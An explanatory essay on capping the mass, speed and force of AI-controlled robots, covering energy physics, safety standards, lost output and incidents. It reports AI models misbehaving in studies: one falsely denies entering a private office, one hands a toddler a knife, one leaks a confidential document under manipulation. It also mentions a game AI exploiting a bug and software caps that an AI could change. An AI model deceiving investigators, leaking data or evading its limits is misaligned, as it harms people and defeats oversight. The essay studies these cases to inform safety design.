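# Limits on the size, speed and power of AI-controlled machines: what safety they buy and what output they cost

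## How a machine's mass, speed and force set the harm it can do

Software directs the movement of robot arms, self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and driverless tractors, and that software is increasingly an AI system. Engineers call the part that determines how the machine moves the controller. A controller error can send the machine into a person. Designers can reduce the harm by improving the controller so that it makes fewer errors, or by restricting the machine's capability, meaning its mass, speed, force, power or range. A less capable machine does less damage when something goes wrong, but it usually gets less done too. Regulators and manufacturers have judged very differently, from one kind of machine to the next, whether the safety is worth the lost work.

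### Chance and severity

Machine-safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition appears in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, the international standard on general principles of safe machine design. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Suppose a warehouse robot runs into someone once in 100,000 hours of work, and the victim loses ten working days on average. The expected harm is ten lost days per 100,000 hours. A controller that halves the number of collisions would reduce this to five days, and so would a weaker robot that hits people just as often but injures them less, so that they lose five days on average.

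The two improvements are worth the same on paper, but a machine's mass and speed are easier to check than its controller's failure rate. A tester can measure mass and top speed in a few minutes with a scale and a speed gun. A claim about how often a controller fails has to cover situations that nobody has tried yet, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects reasons to be wary of such claims. A system that learned its task in a deliberately noisy environment can still have catastrophic failures that never appeared in training, and changing a single pixel can make an image classifier misread a picture. Controllers have improved a great deal since 2021, but the statistical difficulty does not depend on how a controller is built. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in a million hours, a tester needs about three million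 hours without a failure, and a software update puts the result in doubt again.

A physical limit also works regardless of what caused the bad decision. The cause may be a programming error, a dirty camera, an intruder who has taken over the controls, or an AI system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, but none of these makes a 20-kilogram machine heavier. Williams and Yampolskiy tie the need for safeguards to the damage that the equipment under the AI's control could do, not to how sophisticated the controller is. They give the example of a welding robot, which has a simple control program but which factories surround with several layers of protection because its arm can badly injure someone.

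### Energy, mass and force

A moving body's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, and in a collision some of that energy goes into whatever it hits. Because speed is squared, reducing a machine's speed removes more energy than reducing its mass by the same proportion. A 20-kilogram robot moving at 2 metres per second, a fast walking pace, carries 40 joules. Halving its mass would reduce that to 20 joules, and halving its speed would reduce it to 10. A 1,500-kilogram car carries about 145,000 joules at 50 kilometres per hour and 36,000 at 25. An object dropped from about 10 metres lands at 50 kilometres per hour, and one dropped from 2.5 metres lands at half that speed.

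Only part of this energy goes into injuring a person who is free to move, because the machine throws the person forward and keeps some of the energy itself. The energy available to deform the two bodies depends on a combined mass, m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), which is always smaller than the mass of the lighter body. With a 75-kilogram person, the combined mass is 12.5 kilograms for a 15-kilogram robot, 71 for a 1,500-kilogram car and just under 75 for a 15-tonne truck. Making a robot lighter therefore reduces this energy considerably if the robot weighs about as much as a person or less. Replacing the truck with the car reduces it by less than 5%, so for vehicles of that size the harm depends mainly on speed. The machine's full mass does count, however, when it runs over a person or pins them against a wall.

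The average force of an impact is the energy divided by the distance over which the body absorbs it. If 40 joules go into one centimetre of skin and muscle, the force averages 4,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 400 kilograms. Three centimetres of foam on the robot, fully compressed, would reduce the average to 1,000 newtons without making the robot weaker. An arm that slowly presses a hand against a table has almost no kinetic energy, but it can still injure the hand because its motor keeps pushing. A speed limit does little to prevent this, so standards for robot arms that may touch people set thresholds for contact force as well. Power, the rate at which the motor can supply energy, determines how quickly a machine becomes dangerous. A 100-watt motor needs at least 0.4 seconds to bring the 20-kilogram robot up to 2 metres per second. These figures are a poor guide to the harm a machine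 can do while holding a knife, because a blade concentrates a small force on a very small area.

Doubling every length of a machine, with the same materials and proportions, multiplies its mass by eight, so at the same speed it carries eight times the energy. If it topples, it releases sixteen times the energy, because it also falls twice as far. For example, a walking robot 80 centimetres tall that weighs 8 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 31 joules when it topples to the floor. A robot of the same shape at 1.6 metres weighs 64 kilograms and releases about 500 joules. This scaling is the basis for the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning about standing near full-size walking robots. But a machine with half the dimensions also has half the reach, and a cargo hold scaled down with it carries an eighth of the volume.

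### Time to stop, time to get out of the way

Speed affects the chance of a collision as well as its severity. A machine keeps moving while its sensors and software react, and then while it brakes. Its stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t is its reaction time and a is its deceleration, assumed to be steady. Hard braking on a dry road slows a vehicle at about 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a vehicle that reacts in half a second needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, including 7 metres before braking begins. From 25 kilometres per hour, it needs about 7 metres in total.

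If a pedestrian is in the road 15 metres ahead, the slower vehicle stops with 8 metres to spare, while the faster one is still travelling at about 32 kilometres per hour when it reaches the pedestrian. Halving the speed prevents this collision, so a speed limit can reduce the chance of a collision, as better software does, as well as its severity.

A slower machine also gives people more time to get out of its way. A robot that starts toward someone 2 metres away arrives in one second at 2 metres per second and in four seconds at half a metre per second. Most people can step aside in four seconds, but a toddler may not, and someone who is asleep will not.

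Williams and Yampolskiy list four factors that determine whether a machine's supervisor can intervene in time: the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how well the supervisor can see the state of the system, how much attention they pay, and whether they can correct a fault once they notice it. On an assembly line, a few seconds pass between steps, so an operator can often stop an incident before it becomes an accident. Automated stock trading has no such delay. Slowing a machine lengthens the delay but doesn't improve the other three factors. Attention in particular tends to fade as automation improves, because an operator who rarely has to act stops watching closely. Extra seconds probably help a person in the machine's path, who has a strong reason to watch it, more than they help a supervisor at a screen.

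### Where the idea comes from

The idea that injury is a problem of energy goes back to William Haddon, an American physician who later led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and then the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Runyan and Baker, in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, summarise his view that energy damages the body when it arrives in amounts or at rates the body cannot withstand. Haddon modelled this on infectious disease, with energy in place of the microbe. The comparison shifts attention from whoever made the mistake to the energy that does the damage and the points where someone could interrupt its path.

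Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies*, listed ten strategies for preventing energy damage, in logical order. The first is to prevent the "marshalling" of the energy, for instance by not making a dangerous product. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* sorts the strategies into broader groups. Capability restriction belongs to the group that reduces the amount of energy, which includes building cars that cannot go as fast. Other groups change how energy reaches the body, as a padded dashboard does, or keep people and energy apart in space or time, as barriers and traffic signals do.

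Most of Haddon's measures are passive, meaning they protect people without requiring them to do anything. Runyan and Baker think this is why they tend to work better than efforts to change behaviour, which depend on everyone knowing what to do and doing it every time. Some large-scale evidence supports the energy approach. Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety* cites an estimate that American vehicle safety standards built on it saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. This is evidence that managing the energy of a crash saves lives, but it is only indirect evidence for making machines weaker, because the standards did not cap the top speed of cars.

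Chemical engineers arrived at a similar idea, called inherently safer design, from a different kind of accident. It means removing or shrinking a hazard in the design itself before adding guards, sensors or warnings. In 1974 a cloud of vapour exploded at a plant in Flixborough, England, after a leak from equipment that held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, argued that engineers usually dealt with hazards too late in the design, by adding protective equipment to control them. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he sums up the alternative as "what you don't have, can't leak" and recommends using less of the dangerous material, using a safer one, using it under milder conditions, or removing the dangerous operation. He also asks whether the designer can limit the energy available.

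One of his smaller examples applies well to an AI-run machine. Waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with sulphuric acid or carbon dioxide. The dosing equipment can add too much of either, but only the sulphuric acid would make the water dangerous, because excess carbon dioxide doesn't dissolve.

Kletz also distinguishes inherent safety from protection that works without anyone activating it. Fire insulation is protection of this kind, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A non-flammable material doesn't have this weakness. Speed limits on machines differ in the same way. A small motor cannot drive a robot faster than its power allows, whereas a technician, an intruder or conceivably the AI system itself might change a speed cap set in software. Anyone told that a machine is limited to a certain speed may want to ask which kind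 of limit it has.

He called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Safer designs bring hazards of their own. For example, a compact rotating device that can replace a tall distillation column holds a smaller amount of dangerous liquid but has more moving parts. The device could also halve the capital cost of distillation equipment, yet few companies had installed it, partly because managers did not trust rotating machinery and partly because the saving was small next to the cost of a whole project. Robot designers face a harder trade-off, because a slower robot generally makes less, whereas smaller equipment in a chemical plant often costs less and makes just as much product.

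### The order of measures in standards and law

The machinery safety standard ISO 12100 turns this preference into a three-step sequence. The first step is inherently safe design, which ISO defines as eliminating hazards or reducing risks by changing the machine's design or operating characteristics, without guards or protective devices. Lowering the machine's top speed is one example. The second step is safeguarding, for hazards that the designer cannot reasonably eliminate and risks that design cannot reduce enough. The third is information for the user, such as warning signs and instructions.

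The 2025 draft would bring machine learning and cyber threats into the standard's scope. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, ISO's members voted it down at the end of 2025, leaving the 2010 edition as the reference. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, lists a new draft as open for comment until September 2026.

European law sets the same order. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers first to eliminate hazards or, if they cannot, minimise risks through design, then to take protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally to inform users of any risks still left. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers.

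Neither text obliges a manufacturer to build the weakest machine possible. The Regulation also requires machinery to be fit for its function, so a press must have enough force to do its work. The order therefore determines what a designer must consider first, but not how much usefulness to give up. When a machine needs the dangerous energy to do its job, the designer moves on to guards.

The Regulation also restricts the controllers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the legal phrase that covers machines that learn. The control system must not make such a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. These rules address the weakness of limits that exist only in software, but a prohibition is a weaker safeguard than a motor without the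 power to exceed the limit.

More detailed European rules for AI in machinery are still to come. In June 2026 the EU adopted a law that exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act and lets the European Commission add requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*). In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the Commission has until August 2028 to do this and that nobody yet knows how much of the AI Act's protection will survive the transfer. They have a point about the gap, although the Regulation already has clauses on learning machines. For now, manufacturers have a clear duty to consider a machine's physical hazards first, but they know much less about what the EU will require of its AI.

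### What a limit costs

The output lost by slowing a machine is easiest to calculate when the machine repeats one task. Suppose a robot arm takes 10 seconds to complete each repetition, or cycle, and so completes 360 an hour. It moves for 4 seconds of each cycle and spends the other 6 gripping, waiting, or holding a part while another machine works on it. At half speed the movement takes 8 seconds, the cycle takes 14, and output falls to 257 cycles an hour, a loss of 29%. If the arm moved for only 1 second of the original 10, halving its speed would lengthen the cycle to 11 seconds and reduce output by 9%.

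If movement takes up a share f of the cycle and the machine runs at a fraction s of its old speed, output falls to 1/(1 − f + f/s) of what it was. The table shows the results for a 10-second cycle.

| Seconds of movement in the cycle | Output lost at half speed | Output lost at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 23% |
| 4 | 29% | 55% |
| 8 | 44% | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% |

The bottom row describes a machine that does nothing but move, such as a truck on a long motorway run. A speed limit reduces such a machine's output in proportion to the cut in speed, while an arm that mostly waits loses little. An arm that already has to wait for a slower machine further down the line may lose no output. The formula also overstates the loss on short movements if the limit applies only to top speed, because an arm that is still accelerating halfway through its path may never have reached the old maximum.

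The first reduction in speed removes the most energy for the output lost. Going from full to half speed removes 75% of the kinetic energy and cuts the output of the arm that moves for 4 seconds by 29%. Halving the speed again removes only another 19% of the original energy and cuts output by a further 26% of the original. The second reduction is hard to justify unless an injury threshold lies between half and quarter speed.

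Slowing a machine down can improve safety less per job than per hour of movement. At half speed, a machine needs twice the moving time to finish the same job. If its controller makes bad decisions at a steady rate per hour of movement, each job now includes twice as many of them, each with a quarter of the energy. The total energy in those bad decisions therefore falls by half per job, compared with three quarters per hour. A slower machine also stops in a shorter distance, which helps offset the extra bad decisions, so the net effect depends on the machine and on where its errors come from.

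Limits on machines also cause losses that cycle time does not measure. A lighter arm generally carries a smaller payload. A longer arm's tip moves faster when the shoulder turns at the same rate, so a cap on tip speed restricts machines with a long reach the most. A smaller vehicle has room for a smaller battery, which may shorten its range. Some tasks become impossible. For example, lifting a 10-kilogram box takes 98 newtons, so a robot limited to 50 newtons cannot lift it. Buying more robots can make up for a percentage loss in output, but more robots of the same kind still cannot lift the box if each works alone.

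### Fixed limits and the alternatives to them

The limits discussed so far are fixed, which means they apply whatever the machine senses. A conditional limit applies only in certain circumstances, most often when sensors detect a person nearby, so it can reduce output less. In the same example, if people are near the arm for a tenth of its working time and it runs at half speed only then, it loses about 3% of its output on average, instead of 29% under a fixed limit.

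With a conditional limit, safety again depends on something working properly. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift with an AI system that detects people and applies the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and only the driver's braking prevents a collision. When the sensor misses someone, a machine with a conditional limit carries its full energy in the situation where the limit was supposed to apply. A fixed limit on the forklift's speed would have given the driver more room to stop whether or not the AI had recognised the colleague.

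Separation leaves the machine at full power and keeps people out of its reach with a fence, a closed site or a separate lane. The Machinery Regulation requires that fixed guards can be opened or removed only with tools, and that certain movable guards be wired so that opening one stops the machine. Separation suits a welding cell or an open-cast mine. It takes up space, rules out work that people and machines do side by side, and is useless in a kitchen, where the machine is there to help the people in the room. It also tends to fail when somebody has to go inside to clear a blockage or make a repair.

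The remaining alternative to a physical limit is a more reliable controller, and it is the strongest one because it need not reduce output. If a limit quarters the severity of each accident and leaves their number unchanged, a controller that has a tenth as many accidents at full speed reduces total harm more. But it is hard to confirm the tenfold improvement until the machine has driven or lifted for long enough. A fixed limit can cover that period, and the owner can relax it as the record grows, provided somebody keeps the record and is willing to act on it, even when it supports keeping the limit.

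## Estimating the worst an AI-run machine could do: the robot vacuum cleaner

Before deciding how weak to make a machine, a designer needs to estimate the harm it could do at full strength. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest imagining that a human adversary controls the machine and wants to do as much harm as possible. The harm this adversary could do is the machine's maximum possible damage, which includes financial losses, injuries and any other kind of harm. They chose a human adversary because the true worst case would require either an absurdly unlikely malfunction or a superhuman AI.

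They treat the figure as an upper limit and expect nearly all accidents to fall far below it, since few accidents involve anyone who wants to cause harm. They found some malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents they reviewed in a public database of AI failures. They also admit that the figure is very hard to predict, as with a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. One analyst might put the worst outcome at a lost day of production, because a backup system would take over. Another might assume that the backup fails too, and count the loss of the reactor core. A third might assume that the containment also fails, and count harm to millions of people.

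### The $200 estimate

Williams and Yampolskiy also rate how easily an accident could spread. They look at coupling, which is how tightly the AI connects to other components and its surroundings, and complexity, which is how hard the interactions are to predict. An accident is most likely to spread when both are high.

They then combine the machine's energy level with its knowledge gap, which is the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. The table shows how much damage they expect from each combination and the most distant group of people the damage could reach.

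| Energy level | Small knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | Large knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low damage, users | Low damage, users | Medium damage, future generations |
| Medium | Medium damage, bystanders | Medium damage, bystanders | High damage, future generations |
| High | High damage, bystanders | High damage, bystanders | Catastrophic damage, future generations |

One of their worked examples is the Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum cleaner. An adversary controlling it could knock over furniture, drive it down the stairs or into water, and leave the floor dirty. They estimate the damage at about $200. The Roomba has a small battery, and engineers understand vacuum cleaners and wheeled robots well, so it belongs in the top left cell of the table. They rate its coupling and complexity as moderate, because a small change to a room can send it along a very different path.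 The owner may ignore it for weeks, but can easily reset it, replace it or clean the floor by hand. If this analysis is right, making the vacuum less powerful would make it hardly any safer.

### Hair and house fires

In a footnote, Williams and Yampolskiy concede that a similar robot has already done more harm than they thought possible. According to The Daily Telegraph's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), a robot vacuum sucked up the hair of a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, while she slept on the floor. The pain woke her, and she called the fire department when she could not free herself. Two paramedics got her loose. She lost some hair but was not seriously injured. Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015) adds that iRobot said the vacuum was not one of its models.

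The footnote places the incident after the analysis was written, but it happened in January 2015, six years before the date on the paper. A search of past accidents might have found the harm that the analysis missed. The analysis also seems to assume that people sleep in beds. Sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, and it puts a person's head within reach of a machine that could otherwise only bump into feet.

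Damage from a house fire in Hawaii exceeded the estimate by much more. The fire started in Kailua in April 2024, when a robot vacuum knocked a heat gun to the floor, switching it on. The Honolulu Fire Department's *CAUSE OF RESIDENTIAL BUILDING FIRE IN KAILUA WAS ACCIDENTAL* (2024) puts the damage at $700,000 to the building and $60,000 to its contents. That is 3,800 times the $200 maximum, and no adversary was involved. The Register's *Goodbye cruel world* (2013) describes an earlier fire in Austria, in which a cleaning robot started up on a kitchen worktop, where its owner had apparently left it switched off, and drove onto the hotplate of a wood-burning stove.

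The vacuum supplied almost none of the energy in either fire. A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second carries about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, whereas a typical heat gun gives off about 1,500 joules every second. A limit on a machine's own energy therefore doesn't limit the energy it can release from other things. Making the vacuum weaker would not have helped much, because a robot too weak to knock over a heat gun might not get over the edge of a rug. Putting the heat gun away would have prevented the fire without making the vacuum less useful.

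These fires are a reason to distrust the $200 figure, but they don't show that robot vacuums are too dangerous to sell. If one vacuum in a million caused a fire like the one in Kailua each year, the annual cost would average 76 cents per vacuum. Judging whether a restriction is worth having requires knowing how often the worst case happens as well as how bad it is.

The energy rating can mislead even more when a weak machine has an important job. Williams and Yampolskiy also analyse HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL's control of life support is in the same cell of the table as the vacuum, because life support uses little energy and engineers understand it well. Yet they put the maximum damage at $10 billion and the lives of four astronauts. The rating can also mislead when a weak machine is in a delicate place. A vacuum that pulls out a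 power lead is a nuisance in a living room but might kill someone in an intensive care ward.

### When nobody can say why the controller failed

Despite these faults, the method has an advantage when an AI system is in control, because it works even if nobody knows how many ways the controller can fail or how likely each one is. If no failure can do more than a certain amount of damage, D, then the average damage per failure is at most D, whatever the causes. An engineer can work out this limit without diagnosing any failures, provided that D accounts for the heat guns and sleeping people around the machine.

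The maximum also stays the same when the controller changes. If a manufacturer replaced the Roomba's navigation program with a language model, the knowledge gap might go from small to large, which would move the robot from the top left cell of the table to the top right. ("Future generations" makes little sense for a vacuum cleaner, but much of the framework comes from research on nuclear and industrial accidents.) But an adversary with full control of the same hardware could do no more harm than before.

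Finding out why an AI controller failed can be very hard, and asking it may not help. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend scepticism about plausible explanations from AI systems, which they compare to the explanations given by patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. In these patients, the left hemisphere confidently invents reasons for what the right one did. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found something similar when they gave Anthropic's Claude models control of a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 simulations, the model Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had, so an investigator who relied on its account would have got the basic facts wrong.

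Failure rates are also changing too fast for anyone to rely on a measured rate for long. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, kept the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the same OpenAI model completed 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks on a physical two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks how many of the tasks in five benchmarks the best system can finish in at least four attempts out of five. That share grew from 17% to 25%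 over a year, then reached 43% only three months later.

The 39 failures out of 100 were not necessarily accidents. An episode fails if the dish is not in the dishwasher rack, if the melody on the toy piano is wrong, or if more than 5% of the water misses the coffee dripper. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes, whereas in the navigation episodes every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. A dish left on the table hurts nobody, so a low score may mean that the robot is useless but harmless. Spilled water is harder to judge, because the score is the same whether the water is cold or boiling and whether or not a child is standing underneath.

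A completed task can be dangerous too. In simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the smaller model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. They designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this isn't a real-world rate. In text-only versions of the same situations, the models nearly always behaved well. But delivering the knife requires finding, gripping and carrying it, so a more skilled robot would do it more reliably. A force limit would hardly interfere, because lifting a 200-gram knife takes only 2 newtons.

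*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes failures in a simulated apartment that took equally little strength. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model in the Artificial Analysis test, left a tap running until the sink overflowed. It also watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it spent 8 seconds deciding and turned the burner off about 90 seconds too late, so the egg charred. A slower arm would have reached the knob even later, so a speed limit could make this kind of accident worse.

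These results support physical limits mainly as protection against collisions and crushing. As controllers improve, they should drop fewer things and hit fewer people, which weakens the case for a limit. But they also become more able to do whatever harm the body allows, which strengthens it. A skilled controller could come near the most harm a human adversary could do with the same arms and hands, while a clumsy one may never do so.

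### Who can change the limit

An estimate of the maximum damage should count a limit only if an adversary with full control of the AI could not remove it. A small motor passes this test, but a speed cap inside the AI's own program does not. A cap in separate software can pass if it runs on its own processor and checks every command sent to the motors, and if the AI has no way to rewrite it. However, if one remote account can update both the AI and the cap, an intruder who steals its password can change both.

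Williams and Yampolskiy explain why confinement by software alone is fragile. In 2018 an AI system playing a video game for a high score made seemingly random moves that exploited a bug, and its score rose sharply without any further progress in the game. They infer that any program meant to restrict an AI's outputs might contain a similar flaw, and add that virtual machines, which people often use as an extra layer of protection, also have flaws. For machines that can do a lot of damage, they recommend conventional safeguards that contain no AI, along with human oversight.

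Written instructions to the AI are weaker still. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models steered a small wheeled robot, built on an iRobot base, around a home or office. The best model at the time completed 40% of the tasks, against 95% for people using the same controls. Some runs sent the robot down the stairs. Once told that it was a wheeled robot, the AI began to avoid stairs, but it often failed to tell them from ramps. When it moved closer to photograph a staircase as a warning, its imprecise driving took it over the edge. Following the instruction required the AI to recognise stairs and steer accurately, the two things it did poorly.

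The real-robot tests in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* included a limit that the AI controlled and others that it did not. In one test, the finger joints of a robot hand kept stalling under load, and the only guard against overheating was a temperature threshold that GPT-6 Astra had set for itself. The attempt stopped when the hand reached that threshold, 62 °C, but the model could presumably have set it at 80 °C instead. On a different robot, two of three attempts to insert a plug ended in a collision fault in a joint, and the model could not recover from such hardware-level faults. A limit outside the AI's control should work this way, although here it also meant that those two attempts failed.

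### Seven thousand vacuums at once

Williams and Yampolskiy's $200 figure is per robot, but robot vacuums often share a manufacturer, a software update and a server. In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that identified him as its owner. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026).

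If an intruder did $200 of damage with each of the 7,000 vacuums, the total would be $1.4 million. If one home in a thousand had something like a heat gun within reach, seven houses could also burn, at about $760,000 each. Ordinary accidents might eventually add up to the same amount, but they would be spread over years, and the manufacturer could fix the fault after the first few. A single intruder or faulty update can affect every machine before anyone has learned from the first accident. Limiting each vacuum's weight or speed reduces the damage it can do, but not the number that can fail at once.

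Most of what Azdoufal could access was unrelated to movement. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* lists live camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status data. He reported the flaw to The Verge, a news site, instead of exploiting it, and DJI says it has fixed the problem. Sharrock and colleagues showed that data can also leak without an intruder. They made a model believe that its robot's battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a colleague's laptop, which displayed a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without recognizing that the document was confidential. Limits on mass, speed or force can't prevent such leaks. Leaving out the camera and microphone would prevent leaks of images and audio, but the robot would then need other sensors to find its way.

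Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a wifi connection with a mapping and control interface, because it lets the owner see what the vacuum is doing. This is reasonable for a single vacuum, but they based their coupling rating only on how the robot senses and maps its surroundings. If thousands of vacuums depend on one server, their coupling is arguably high, which raises the risk of a spreading accident from medium to high under Williams and Yampolskiy's scoring. An interface that works only within the home would avoid this dependence and still give the owner most of the same information, but the owner could not start the vacuum from the office.

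### The climber and the chalk

Safety measures may also encourage people to build more dangerous machines. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) develop this worry into a general argument against AI safety work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. They say it would be wrong to give it to her, because she would fall from a greater height and might die instead of breaking a few bones.

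Their argument about AI has the same structure. They assume that a serious failure is certain to happen, and that the outcome will probably be worse the more powerful AI is when it first fails. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. So if we should not do what we expect to make things worse, we should not take these measures. By a serious failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think the argument would work with some other definitions.

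A robot vacuum will not kill 10,000 people, so a fair test of the argument needs a smaller failure. Suppose failure means a serious injury and power means the machine's kinetic energy. The argument then does not apply to a fixed speed limit, because the limit does not let the machine reach a higher energy before it fails. The limit is more like a short rope anchored to the ground than like climbing chalk, because the climber may still fall at any time but never from higher than the rope's length.

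Cappelen and colleagues concede something close to this in a footnote. Once the climber is so high that any fall would kill her, extra height makes no difference, so the argument stops applying at the point of maximum damage. They doubt that AI has such a maximum, since it could do worse things to people than kill them. A machine with a hardware limit does have a maximum, at least for the damage it can do with its own body. Its designers can keep improving the software without worrying that a later failure will involve a more powerful machine. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that some measures both prevent falls and soften them, such as handles on the rock face that the climber can grab on the way down. Lower speed likewise makes a robot's collisions rarer and milder.

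Their focus on the first failure is less convincing for machines that will have many accidents. They discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. They agree that saving it is right, even though the first attack would then be the larger one on the town. Household robots will probably have thousands of small accidents, and the total harm matters more than the size of the first one.

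The argument is stronger when applied to what people do once a limit is in place. Limits on the body leave the AI free to become more intelligent and to control more machines, and a robot that seems harmless is easier to sell in large numbers. Success can also lead a company to remove the limit. For example, a company that would not dare to sell a home robot at full speed might sell it at quarter speed, record no injuries in two years, and then raise the speed fourfold, which multiplies the kinetic energy by sixteen. The record came from a robot that people could easily avoid, so it is poor evidence about the faster one. Here the limit helped create the danger, because without it the robot would not have been in people's homes at all. Cappelen and colleagues do not establish how often this happens, and it depends more on the company than on the machine. Raising the speed in small steps, with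 a new safety record at each, would reduce the danger, but the robot would work more slowly in the meantime.

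## Robot arms that may touch people: limits on force and pressure

American factories have used robot arms since 1961, and for decades the only accepted way to make one safe was to put a guard around it, as the engineer Mike Garman explains in *Understanding Collaborative Robot Safety*. The first model, the Unimate, had a capacity of 500 pounds (227 kilograms), according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a guide from the American standards body ANSI. Arms like it went through their programmed movements even when someone was in the way.

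In January 1979 a machine at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says a robot's arm hit him in the head and calls him the first person to die this way. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), gives a different and probably more reliable account. Williams had gone up to the third level of an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. The family said the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn people it was near.

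Fences prevent many such accidents, but people get past them. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died in 1981. Opening the robot's fence would have cut the power, but he jumped over it and accidentally set the arm moving, and the arm crushed him.

Three years later, a die-casting operator in Michigan got past a safety rail, and a robot pinned him between its back end and a steel pole. According to the CDC report *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, the robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest until his heart and breathing stopped. He died five days later, and the medical examiner found no physical signs of crushing. A speed limit alone would not have been enough to protect him, because a slower robot with the same motors could have killed him in the same way.

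His employer replaced the rail with a chain-link fence. But the same report cites surveys in which unauthorised entry accounted for only 11% of robot injuries in Japan and 5% in Sweden. The largest share of injuries happened while someone was programming or repairing the robot. Before a person and a robot arm could work on the same part without a fence, engineers had to work out how hard a robot may hit someone.

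### From one speed limit to a table of body parts

The first international limits, in the 2006 edition of the industrial robot safety standard ISO 10218, allowed people to work beside an arm if it met any one of three conditions: its tip moved no faster than 0.25 metres per second, its power stayed below 80 watts, or its static force stayed below 150 newtons. The speed limit is about the speed an object reaches after falling 3 millimetres. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger argued in *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009) that these limits had no basis in measurements of the human body and restricted robots unnecessarily.

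In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that describes four ways for people and robots to share a space. Only one of them, power and force limiting, sets limits on unintended collisions. It allows the arm to hit someone if the force and the pressure both stay below the thresholds for the body part it hits. Force is the total push, and pressure is the force divided by the area of contact. A broad, padded surface usually reaches the force threshold first, while a corner or an edge usually reaches the pressure threshold first.

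When ISO revised its robot standard in 2025, it moved the force and pressure limits unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the part about complete installations, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The main change is that only an application can now count as collaborative, whereas the old specification encouraged people to think of certain robots as safe in themselves. An application includes the robot, its tool, the workpiece, the program and the intended use, as *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) explains.

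The revision also lets manufacturers use less reliable safety controls on robots that are weak enough. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, describes a new class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. Their safety controls usually need to reach only performance level b, which allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Ordinary arms mostly need level d, which allows less than one in a million hours. Most industrial robots will be too strong to qualify for the new class.

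### Why the limits rest on pain

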